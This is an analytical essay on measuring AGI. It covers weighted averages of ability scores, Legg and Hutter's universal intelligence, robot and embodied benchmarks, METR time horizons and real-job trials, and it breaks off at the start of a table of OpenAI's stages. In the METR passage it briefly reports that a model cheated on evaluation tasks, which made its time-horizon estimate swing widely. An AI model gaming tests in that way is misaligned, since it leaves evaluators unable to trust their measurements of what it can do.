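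Sometimes no weighted total can represent every test well. In a subset of 188 models, scores on the mathematics benchmark and on one of the reasoning benchmarks had a correlation (*r*) of −0.64. Sha and Zhao proved that no total with positive weights could have a correlation above 0.42 with both. If the two scores are standardized and weighted equally, the total's correlation with each is √((1 + *r*)/2), or 0.42 in this case. Unequal positive weights raise the total's correlation with one benchmark and lower it with the other.

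### Whether balance is part of generality

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the arithmetic mean gives uneven systems too high a score. People's abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar comparison with an engine, but still add up the scores.

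Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages the generalized mean over every exponent from −1 to 1:

½ ∫ *M*ₚ d*p*, from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1

This gives about 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. The calculation uses an earlier AGI Score of 58% for GPT-5, but the corrected 57% gives almost the same answer.

GPT-5's result is so low mainly because one of its scores is zero, which makes the mean zero for every exponent from −1 to 0. If its score for long-term memory storage rose from 0 to 10 and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 58, but Fourati's measure would double to about 48. Fourati makes a similar change, raising the storage score to 30, and interprets the large increase in the measure as a sign of greater coherence. It might be, but there is no evidence that such a system could do twice as much.

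With negative exponents, the formula would also divide by zero whenever a score is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. This is why the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0. Replacing the zero with 1% would give 39. A measure this sensitive near zero requires very accurate scores for a system's worst abilities, and those scores are often hard to get.

As evidence for the stricter measure, Fourati notes that its score of 24% for GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles solved and an average of ten abilities are on different scales. The results also don't match in the paper's other example, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% on Fourati's measure over 17 benchmarks but solves only 31% of ARC-AGI-2.

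The assumption that generality requires balance looks too strong when applied to people. Someone blind from birth would score zero for visual processing. Even with full marks for the other nine abilities, this person would have a geometric mean of zero and score about 38% on Fourati's measure, yet hardly anyone would conclude that they lack general intelligence.

A better reason to care about balance is that many tasks need several abilities at once. How much a weakness matters then depends on how many tasks need the weak ability and whether the system can do them another way. A system without long-term memory can translate a letter, but it would struggle to manage a building site for a month. Testers could measure what share of real tasks a weakness rules out, which would be more informative than assuming an exponent.

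Fourati's approach also depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-5's score of 70 for reasoning combines its scores on five narrower abilities, including a zero for adaptation. Fourati's weighted geometric mean of the five is 19. Dividing abilities more finely makes it more likely that any system or person will score zero on at least one. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends looking at how the mean changes with the exponent.

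### How a good average can hide unreliability

An average can also hide unevenness within a single ability. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks that the system knows how to do, and the planks between them are its guesses about similar tasks. Longer planks sag more, just as guesses are less reliable the further they are from a known task.

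Suppose a bridge's planks alternate between 2 and 8 metres in length. If each plank counts equally, the average length is 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short planks and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If the user's safety limit is an average of 6 metres, the bridge looks safe by the first average but not by the second.

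In the full model, known tasks lie at random along a line, with an average of *λ* per unit of length, so the average gap between them is 1/*λ*. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/*λ*. The expected squared error in a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Users therefore experience an average squared error of 1/(3*λ*), twice the error in a gap of average length.

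Adding known tasks reduces the error but leaves this factor of two unchanged. In the bridge example, doubling the number of pylons could give planks of 1 and 4 metres, and people would still spend 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Gans suggests this is why AI systems can keep improving on benchmarks and still make surprising mistakes.

The factor of two depends on simplifying assumptions, especially that known tasks are scattered at random and that the benchmark counts each gap once. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users encounter them would give the correct average, but that average would still not show which tasks the system does unreliably. This can matter more to users, because if they know which tasks to avoid, they can benefit from a system that would be too risky to use for everything.

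Reynolds describes a real example of an average hiding changes that cancel out. Researchers added irrelevant context to benchmark questions and compared models' results before and after in 32 cases. A model's average score typically changed by less than 1 percentage point, but scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly 7 points, some up and some down.

### Weighting every possible task

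Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which covers every task a computer could pose, needs no list of abilities but still needs weights. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treats each task as an environment, which responds to an agent's actions with observations and with rewards that add up to at most 1. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter set the weights as follows:

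Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a millionth as much as one that takes 10. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

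The justification for giving simple environments more weight is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. The weighting likewise rewards agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decision making in a wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments that take 100 bits or fewer to describe, although almost all environments take more.

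A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealized computer that can run any program. They note that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit halves a weight, so even 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million.

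Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change the ranking. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, can score almost zero on another.

The proof for AIXI relies on an environment in which one first move brings full reward forever and any other brings none. A suitable machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to make the right first move then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere. Since AIXI's first move is known, the environment's designer can make that move a wrong one.

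Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such machines are contrived, and a ranking that held on every natural machine would still be useful. But nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One researcher tried to judge machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but the equations had no solution. Requiring a machine to be similar to a standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen.

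### Reporting a range

Testers can avoid choosing one set of weights by reporting the results for every reasonable set. If no ability can count more than twice as much as any other, GPT-5's arithmetic mean is between 48 and 66, and GPT-4's is between 19 and 35. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 ranks higher under any of these weights. But GPT-5's range includes 50, so whether it counts as more than halfway to AGI depends on the weights.

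GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so no choice of weights or generalized mean can put GPT-4 ahead, although some produce a tie.

Several benchmark designers check how much their choice of weights affects the rankings. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, reports scores under three sets of weights. Under all three, the same four models lead in the same order and the same model comes last. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models adapt their tone to a prompt, the same four models lead under every combined score, but the order of the top three depends on the weights. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a fairly stable ranking when one category of investment-banking skill counts three times as much.

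Scores are less stable than rankings when the weights change. The best model in *StoreBench* scores 0.61 under one set of weights and 0.75 under another. Its designers did not recalculate pass rates, because they had set the pass marks for the original weights. Anyone who changes the weights of an AGI test would also have to reconsider its cut-off.

To report a range, someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. If one ability could have all the weight, GPT-5's range would be 0 to 100. Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tests grows. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because one can always construct an environment that rewards the weaker agent and punishes the other.

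Some failures are also so serious that no strength can make up for them. Reynolds gives the example of a law firm that rejects any legal memo with an untraceable citation, however good the rest is. Such a firm needs to know how often a system makes that mistake, and it can't work this out from a weighted total, whatever the weights.

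## Leaving out physical and embodied tasks

The three current schemes mostly test thinking, so a system could do well on them without doing any physical task. But "leaving out the body" can mean ignoring whether a system has a body, whether it can do physical work, or whether it understands the physical world. A system can have some of these without the others. A person paralysed from the neck down may know how to change a tyre. A port worker can unload a ship from an office by steering a crane remotely. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body and does physical work, but understands almost nothing about the rooms it cleans.

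### What the three schemes count

Levels of AGI does not require a system to have a body or do physical work, although Morris and colleagues say that physical ability increases a system's generality. Their table defines a general system by its range of non-physical tasks, so physical ability does not affect the rating. Two systems that were equally good at non-physical tasks would get the same rating even if only one could also cook.

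Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They still give one point each for reacting to a single signal, reacting to one of several possible signals, and moving a pointer. The pointer can be a virtual mouse, but the reaction-time tests are harder to reconcile with their aim, because a slow network connection could make a system lose those points no matter how well it thinks.

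The AGI Score does test whether a system understands the physical world. In one sample question, the system sees a suitcase and must identify the path the zipper should follow to start closing it. In others, it must judge whether an animated scene is physically possible, or work out where the stove is if someone stands in front of the refrigerator and faces the kitchen window. Seven of the 100 points depend at least partly on this kind of understanding: 2 for common sense, 2 of the 4 for perception, 2 for visual reasoning and 1 for spatial navigation.

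Of these proposals, DeepMind's cognitive framework includes the most physical abilities. Burnell and colleagues list intuitive physics both as knowledge and as a kind of problem solving, giving gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist as examples. Under generation, they list motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. They also say that a generally intelligent system should be expected to have the abilities on their list. Taken literally, this would rule out any system that can't move things, which is probably not what they meant in a paper about cognition. They think touch, smell and sensing temperature would help a system cook or work in a factory, but consider it unclear how important these senses are for intelligence.

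### Tests that need a body

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the best-known test of this kind. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which means finding the coffee and a mug and working out how to use the coffee maker. Marcus's task of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which Morris and colleagues describe as a variant, is harder because a competent cook has to make many dishes and judge when each one is done.

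Both tests require a body, physical work and an understanding of the physical world, so a failure doesn't show which was missing. A robot could fail because it drops the mug or because it looks for coffee in the washing machine.

The Tong Test, which Yujia Peng and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids part of this problem by using a virtual environment, where a weak motor can't cause a failure. The system has to deal with simulated objects and people, and the environment can generate an unlimited number of tasks. Peng and colleagues define five levels of AGI and also want to test a system's values and whether it sets tasks for itself. A simulation can get friction or the folds of a shirt wrong, though, so a system that succeeds there may still fail in a real kitchen.

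*Toward Embodied AGI*, by Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun (2025), proposes five levels for robots, from those that do single tasks to all-purpose ones. The OECD's indicators also include two physical scales, and some forecasting questions about AGI require a system to control a robot.

### What AI could do with robots in late 2026

General-purpose language models have recently become good at controlling robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes. After five iterations, the model produced an impressive painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its robot index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

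The most varied recent test is in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. One task, a small part of the coffee test, was to pour at least 150 ml of water through a coffee dripper and spill no more than 5%.

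GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks. Across all the models, 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

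Tests on real robots show a similar pattern. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on early experiments with GPT-6 Astra, says the model put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

Progress has been fast, though. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes Ember-0, a test in which a model controls two-armed robots and attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model could tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed. On the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best system now succeeds at least four times in five on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it says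 robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Google DeepMind's strongest result comes from factory work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new model that turns images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), humanoid robots used the model in trials on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. They picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. A separate model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and the combined system succeeded 96% of the time.

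DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long they took. If they succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to almost 100%. If each bracket counts as one attempt, a 96% success rate means a robot would fill a container of 20 without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96^20).

The same model was less reliable at some household tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model's success rates were 0%, 29% and 0%. These are large improvements, but nearly any adult could do all three tasks almost every time.

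### Reasons to leave physical work out

One argument for leaving out physical work is that people who can't move are no less intelligent than anyone else. This is a good reason not to make physical work a condition of intelligence, but it applies equally to sight and hearing, which account for at least 20 of the 100 points in the AGI Score. Anyone who leaves out physical work on these grounds but still tests sight and hearing needs a further reason to treat them differently.

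Disability does show that understanding a task is different from carrying it out. A paralysed person who knows how to change a tyre can talk someone else through it and notice when they loosen the wrong nut. Testers could ask an AI system to do the same while it watches through a camera. This would test practical understanding much more thoroughly than a question about a zipper, and would not require a robot.

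Another argument for leaving out physical tasks is that robotics is a separate bottleneck. Robot hands are clumsier than human ones, and a weak motor shouldn't lower a system's intelligence rating. This argument would be strong if hardware caused most failures, but recent results suggest that software causes many of them. Success on Ember-0 doubled within two months when a new model replaced the old one, and the arm that painted the bridge cost only about $150.

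Some of the remaining failures are also unrelated to motors. 机器之心 reports that GPT-6 Astra usually decides where the robot's hand should go and leaves the individual joints to conventional software. When the model tried to control a four-legged robot directly, which required 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't generate commands fast enough.

Testers could measure how much the hardware matters by having people operate the same robot remotely. If people got the dishes into the rack 95% of the time and a model managed 5%, the robot's hands would not be the main problem. If people also failed, testers would learn little about the model from the task.

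### Reasons to include it

Manual skill is partly cognitive. To tie a knot, a person has to predict how the rope will move, notice when it slips and adjust their grip. CHC theory includes motor skill among its broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude the kinesthetic abilities in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences.

They could reply that their tests already cover much of what makes manual work mentally demanding, such as planning, vision and physical reasoning. That is true, but knowing which way a zipper should go is easier than closing one that keeps snagging. GPT-6 Astra presumably understood that the round puzzle piece belonged in the round slot, but it still failed 18 times out of 20. A battery of questions would miss this weakness. Whether it counts as a mental weakness depends partly on definitions. Burnell and colleagues distinguish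 the ability to carry out an action from the ability to choose it, but include both in their framework.

In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of jobs in the United States, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. A system that can only do remote work would therefore be unable to fully take over most jobs, whether measured by number or by wages.

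This doesn't show that a definition of general intelligence should include physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, count physical tasks towards "Replacement AI" but not towards AGI. The 63% figure also overstates how much work is physical, because a job can require someone's presence for part of the day and still consist largely of thinking, talking and writing. A nurse has to be on the ward but also keeps records and explains treatments.

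The economic argument is much stronger against definitions based on work. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and a system without a robot may not be able to do that. Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. But 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has returned to the field and plans to build humanoid robots, so the earlier closure is now weak evidence of what the company means.

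Finally, a system may need a body to learn some things. Someone who has never held an egg, for example, might not know how hard to grip it, however many descriptions they have read. Morris and colleagues say that embodiment could be critical to some paths towards AGI.

Even if this is true, it doesn't justify making a body part of the definition. If systems without bodies lack important knowledge, they should do badly on tests of that knowledge, and if they do well, they must have acquired it some other way. Astra can control robots without special training, which suggests that a model can learn a great deal about physical action from other data. Its difficulty fitting a puzzle piece is consistent with the opposite view, but it relied on a camera in that experiment, so it may have lacked a sense of touch rather than knowledge.

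### How physical tasks would change the ratings

Under Levels of AGI, the effect of including physical tasks would depend on their share of the battery. Suppose a system is Competent at 90% of cognitive tasks and at no physical ones. If "most tasks" means more than half, the system would remain Competent AGI until physical tasks made up about 44% of the battery. If "most" means at least 80%, it would lose the rating once they made up more than about 11%.

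The comparison with people would make physical tasks especially demanding. Most adults can put a plate in a dishwasher every time, so a robot that succeeded 95% of the time would still be below the median. Astra's 61 successes in the humanoid test therefore don't mean that it is Competent at 61% of the tasks. It would probably fall below the human median on most of the six tasks it performed unreliably.

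Testers could add to the AGI Score the four CHC abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues left out: motor skill, touch, smell and awareness of one's own movements. The table uses equal weights and an assumed score of zero on each added ability, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 have no bodies.

| Abilities counted | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Highest possible score without a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 27% | 57% | 100% |
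| The ten plus motor skill | 25% | 52% | 91% |
| The ten plus all four | 19% | 41% | 71% |

If all four counted, GPT-5 would no longer be more than halfway to AGI, and no chatbot could ever qualify. A system that couldn't smell would lose about 7 points, as many as it could earn for mathematics, which is hard to defend if the system will be used to write contracts. The case for including motor skill is stronger, because so many human activities depend on it.

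A cognitive profile could include physical tasks more easily because it has no total score for them to distort. Testers would need to report motor control separately, since Burnell and colleagues group it with writing and speech in one faculty, generation. Otherwise, a system that writes very well but can't load a dishwasher might get a mediocre generation score that describes neither ability well.

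## Leaving out long tasks and learning over time

Most test items take a person a few minutes, so a battery of them shows little about whether a system can complete a much longer job or improve at it over time. Organizing a conference, for example, can take one person six months, and the same person will probably do it better the following year. None of the three main schemes rules out long tasks in principle, and the obstacles to including them are mostly practical. Morris and colleagues want tasks that resemble real life, Hendrycks and colleagues test recall after days' worth of other experiences, and Burnell and colleagues list planning among the abilities they expect of an AGI.

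### Why most test items are short

Comparing AI systems with humans on long tasks is expensive. Suppose 300 adults each attempt a task that takes 40 hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost $240,000, and many of them would probably quit. For the same money, each person could answer 480 five-minute questions.

The short questions also give a more precise result. If a system completes 5 projects out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 19% to 81%. If it answers 240 out of 480 independent questions correctly, the interval runs from about 45% to 55%.

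Long tasks are also harder to score, because a task like organizing a conference has no answer key. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, avoids this problem by mostly using programming tasks that software can grade. But according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. A program might pass every automatic check and still be too messy for anyone else to maintain.

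### Long tasks and lasting learning

A long task is a single piece of work that people can't easily divide. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Debugging a complex system is a long task if each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

Lasting learning is what a system keeps from one task to the next, and the tasks can be short. A human assistant who schedules meetings for an office might spend five minutes on each, but by the hundredth knows who hates early mornings and which room has the broken projector. A system that starts every session afresh may schedule each meeting competently but will be no better at the hundredth than at the first. A system could also write a large program in one long session and remember nothing about it afterwards.

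The AGI Score does test lasting learning. In its storage category, where GPT-5 scored zero, one task is to apply a person's preferences and corrections "consistently and unprompted over time". Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a session, and say that systems must retain new knowledge and skills to behave robustly. They also distinguish failures of learning, such as when a system can recall old facts but can't take in a correction, from failures of memory, such as when it takes in the correction but later forgets it.

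Testers could measure lasting learning without setting any long tasks. They could give two copies of a system half an hour of the same kind of work every day for a month, with feedback, and reset the second copy each morning. Any difference between the two at the end would show how much the first copy had learned. People could take the same course for comparison, which would require only about 15 hours from each volunteer. The testers would have to decide whether the first copy may keep notes.

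### How errors add up

Leaving out long tasks would matter less if results on short ones predicted them. The simplest prediction is again that a system completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*, where *p* is its chance of getting each step right and it never corrects a mistake. At 99% per step, it would complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). A system that scores 99% on short items can therefore still fail often on long tasks.

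People usually notice and fix some of their mistakes. If a system corrects a fraction *c* of its errors before they do any damage, the probability of success becomes (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))^*n*. Checking can also do harm, because the system may replace a correct step with a wrong one. The table assumes 99% reliability per step before any checking.

| What the system does about errors | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
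|---|---|---|
| Corrects none | 37% | 0.004% |
| Corrects half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Corrects 90% | 90% | 37% |
| Corrects 90%, but spoils 1% of correct steps | 33% | 0.002% |

A system that corrects 90% of its errors can complete a task ten times as long at the same success rate. In the last row, the system catches as many errors as in the third, but it does worse than in the first because it spoils more steps than it repairs. Correction works better when the system knows which steps to doubt, which is part of metacognition.

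Planning can help in a similar way. Suppose the system divides the 100 steps into ten equal stages, tests the result of each stage, and repeats a failed stage once. Each ten-step stage succeeds 90.4% of the time on the first attempt and 99.1% of the time within two attempts. If the tests are perfect, the whole task succeeds 91% of the time, even though the individual steps are no more reliable. This doesn't work for some tasks because they include steps that can't be undone, such as sending an invitation to 500 people.

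An average score on short items doesn't measure how well a system plans and checks its work over a long task. If two systems both score 99% on short items, one could still complete 37% of 100-step tasks and the other 91%, depending on those skills. The AGI Score gives little weight to planning or metacognition.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures long tasks directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. They define length as the time the task takes a human expert. Agents are typically several times faster when they succeed.

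METR's testers first pay skilled professionals to do the tasks, and for most tasks take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then run each model six times per task and fit a curve to its success rate:

*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

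| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
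| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The ranking of models can depend on the level of reliability required. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the uncertainty is too large to be sure of either difference. Many employers would want more than 80% reliability. A rough extrapolation of the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 99% gives a horizon of three to four minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

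As with the models that Mineault and colleagues examined, the 80% horizons are shorter than they would be if every step carried the same risk of failure. GPT-5's results suggest why. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore consistent rather than random, apparently because some tasks required something it couldn't do. A good battery of short tests might identify what that was.

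### How far to trust the horizons

The task suite behind the table has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

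Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if the testers discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

Choices in the analysis also affect the horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. Taking the failed ones into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version,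 so the horizons are better evidence of how fast models improve than of what a particular model can do.

Equal ratios between horizons don't necessarily represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take to complete it. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

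METR has since added longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that AI would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a work week" is rough, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can do only short tasks.

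The new suite also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design an AI test that METR could use in its research. METR's staff considered none of the designs good enough to use, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were only a few such tasks, but they suggest that a model can complete a week of programming and still fail at work whose quality is hard to check.

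The time horizon also leaves out learning over time, because METR's tasks are self-contained. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. An employee with two years' experience might finish in an hour a task that takes a newcomer a day, and the time horizon doesn't show whether an AI could gain that advantage.

### Trials on real jobs

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, game development and video production, and the typical one took a professional more than a working day. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's, and partly finished work gets no credit.

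The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This is very fast progress on work that nobody designed as a test. The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks, because a second professional of equal skill who redid every project would probably do some of them worse than the original and score below 100%. The index doesn't test lasting learning, however, because each project is a separate commission.

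Results from inside AI companies are less impressive than METR's horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well its agents do the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models, so the kind of work matters as well as its length. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

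Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for work at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer. A gap in this direction is believable, since real work is messier and depends more on context, but its size is doubtful. Naam got the longer figures by converting scores on a general index of benchmarks into horizons, not from METR's own tests of those models. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

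Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran a longer test in which Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money in its first month, in spring 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that the shop had become mostly profitable after it introduced newer models, better tools and a second agent as manager. But employees could still talk the agents into bad deals. Both agents endorsed fixing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until another employee told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. The test covered only one shop and had no human shopkeeper for comparison, so it can't show how Claude ranks against people. But it exposed a gullibility that questions about arithmetic or stock control would probably have missed.

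### Whether a definition of AGI needs long tasks

Burnell and colleagues consider ability tests and end-to-end trials on real work complementary. Ability tests help explain why a system fails and how to improve it, while the trials help people decide where to use it and predict its economic effects. On this view, a battery can leave out six-month projects because others will test them in end-to-end trials.

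Critics can object that a definition of AGI shouldn't leave out most of what jobs involve. An employee keeps projects going for months, remembers what colleagues said, and learns what the boss will accept. A system that can't do these things could score well on short tests and still be unable to do an office job.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". That is a good reason to leave out tax law and radiology, which most educated adults know little about, but a much weaker reason to leave out long tasks. Most well-educated adults have written a dissertation, moved house or planned a wedding, so seeing a long project through is the kind of common ability their definition is meant to cover. They do include lasting learning, and a system can't reach 100% without it.

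A battery could still do without long tasks if scores for planning, memory and metacognition reliably predicted success at them. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to show this. Adding even a few month-long projects to a battery would help test whether the scores predict success. If systems with high scores on every ability kept failing the projects, either the list of abilities would be incomplete or the tests would not be measuring those abilities.

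## Ordered stages and the cut-off for AGI

Besides choosing the tasks, testers must decide which results qualify a system as AGI. Some schemes set a single cut-off, while others define a series of stages. Stages are levels only if each one includes the requirements of the one below it. A system then cannot reach Level 4 before Level 3.

Reaching a later stage shows that the earlier ones were reached only if the order has no exceptions. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some never crawl, so a doctor who knows that a child can walk can't be sure that the child ever crawled.

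In Levels of AGI, a system that meets a higher percentile threshold also meets the lower ones. A system that outscores 90% of skilled adults at a task also outscores 50% of them, so an Expert system is always at least Competent. If a company released an Emerging model one year and an Expert one the next, the new model would still meet the requirements for Competent.

### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a different kind of scale. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes its five stages, and The Decoder gives their names. For each stage, the last column of the table adds an example of something that seems to reach it without passing all the earlier ones.

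| Stage | What the AI can do | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Hold a conversation | None, since this is the lowest stage |
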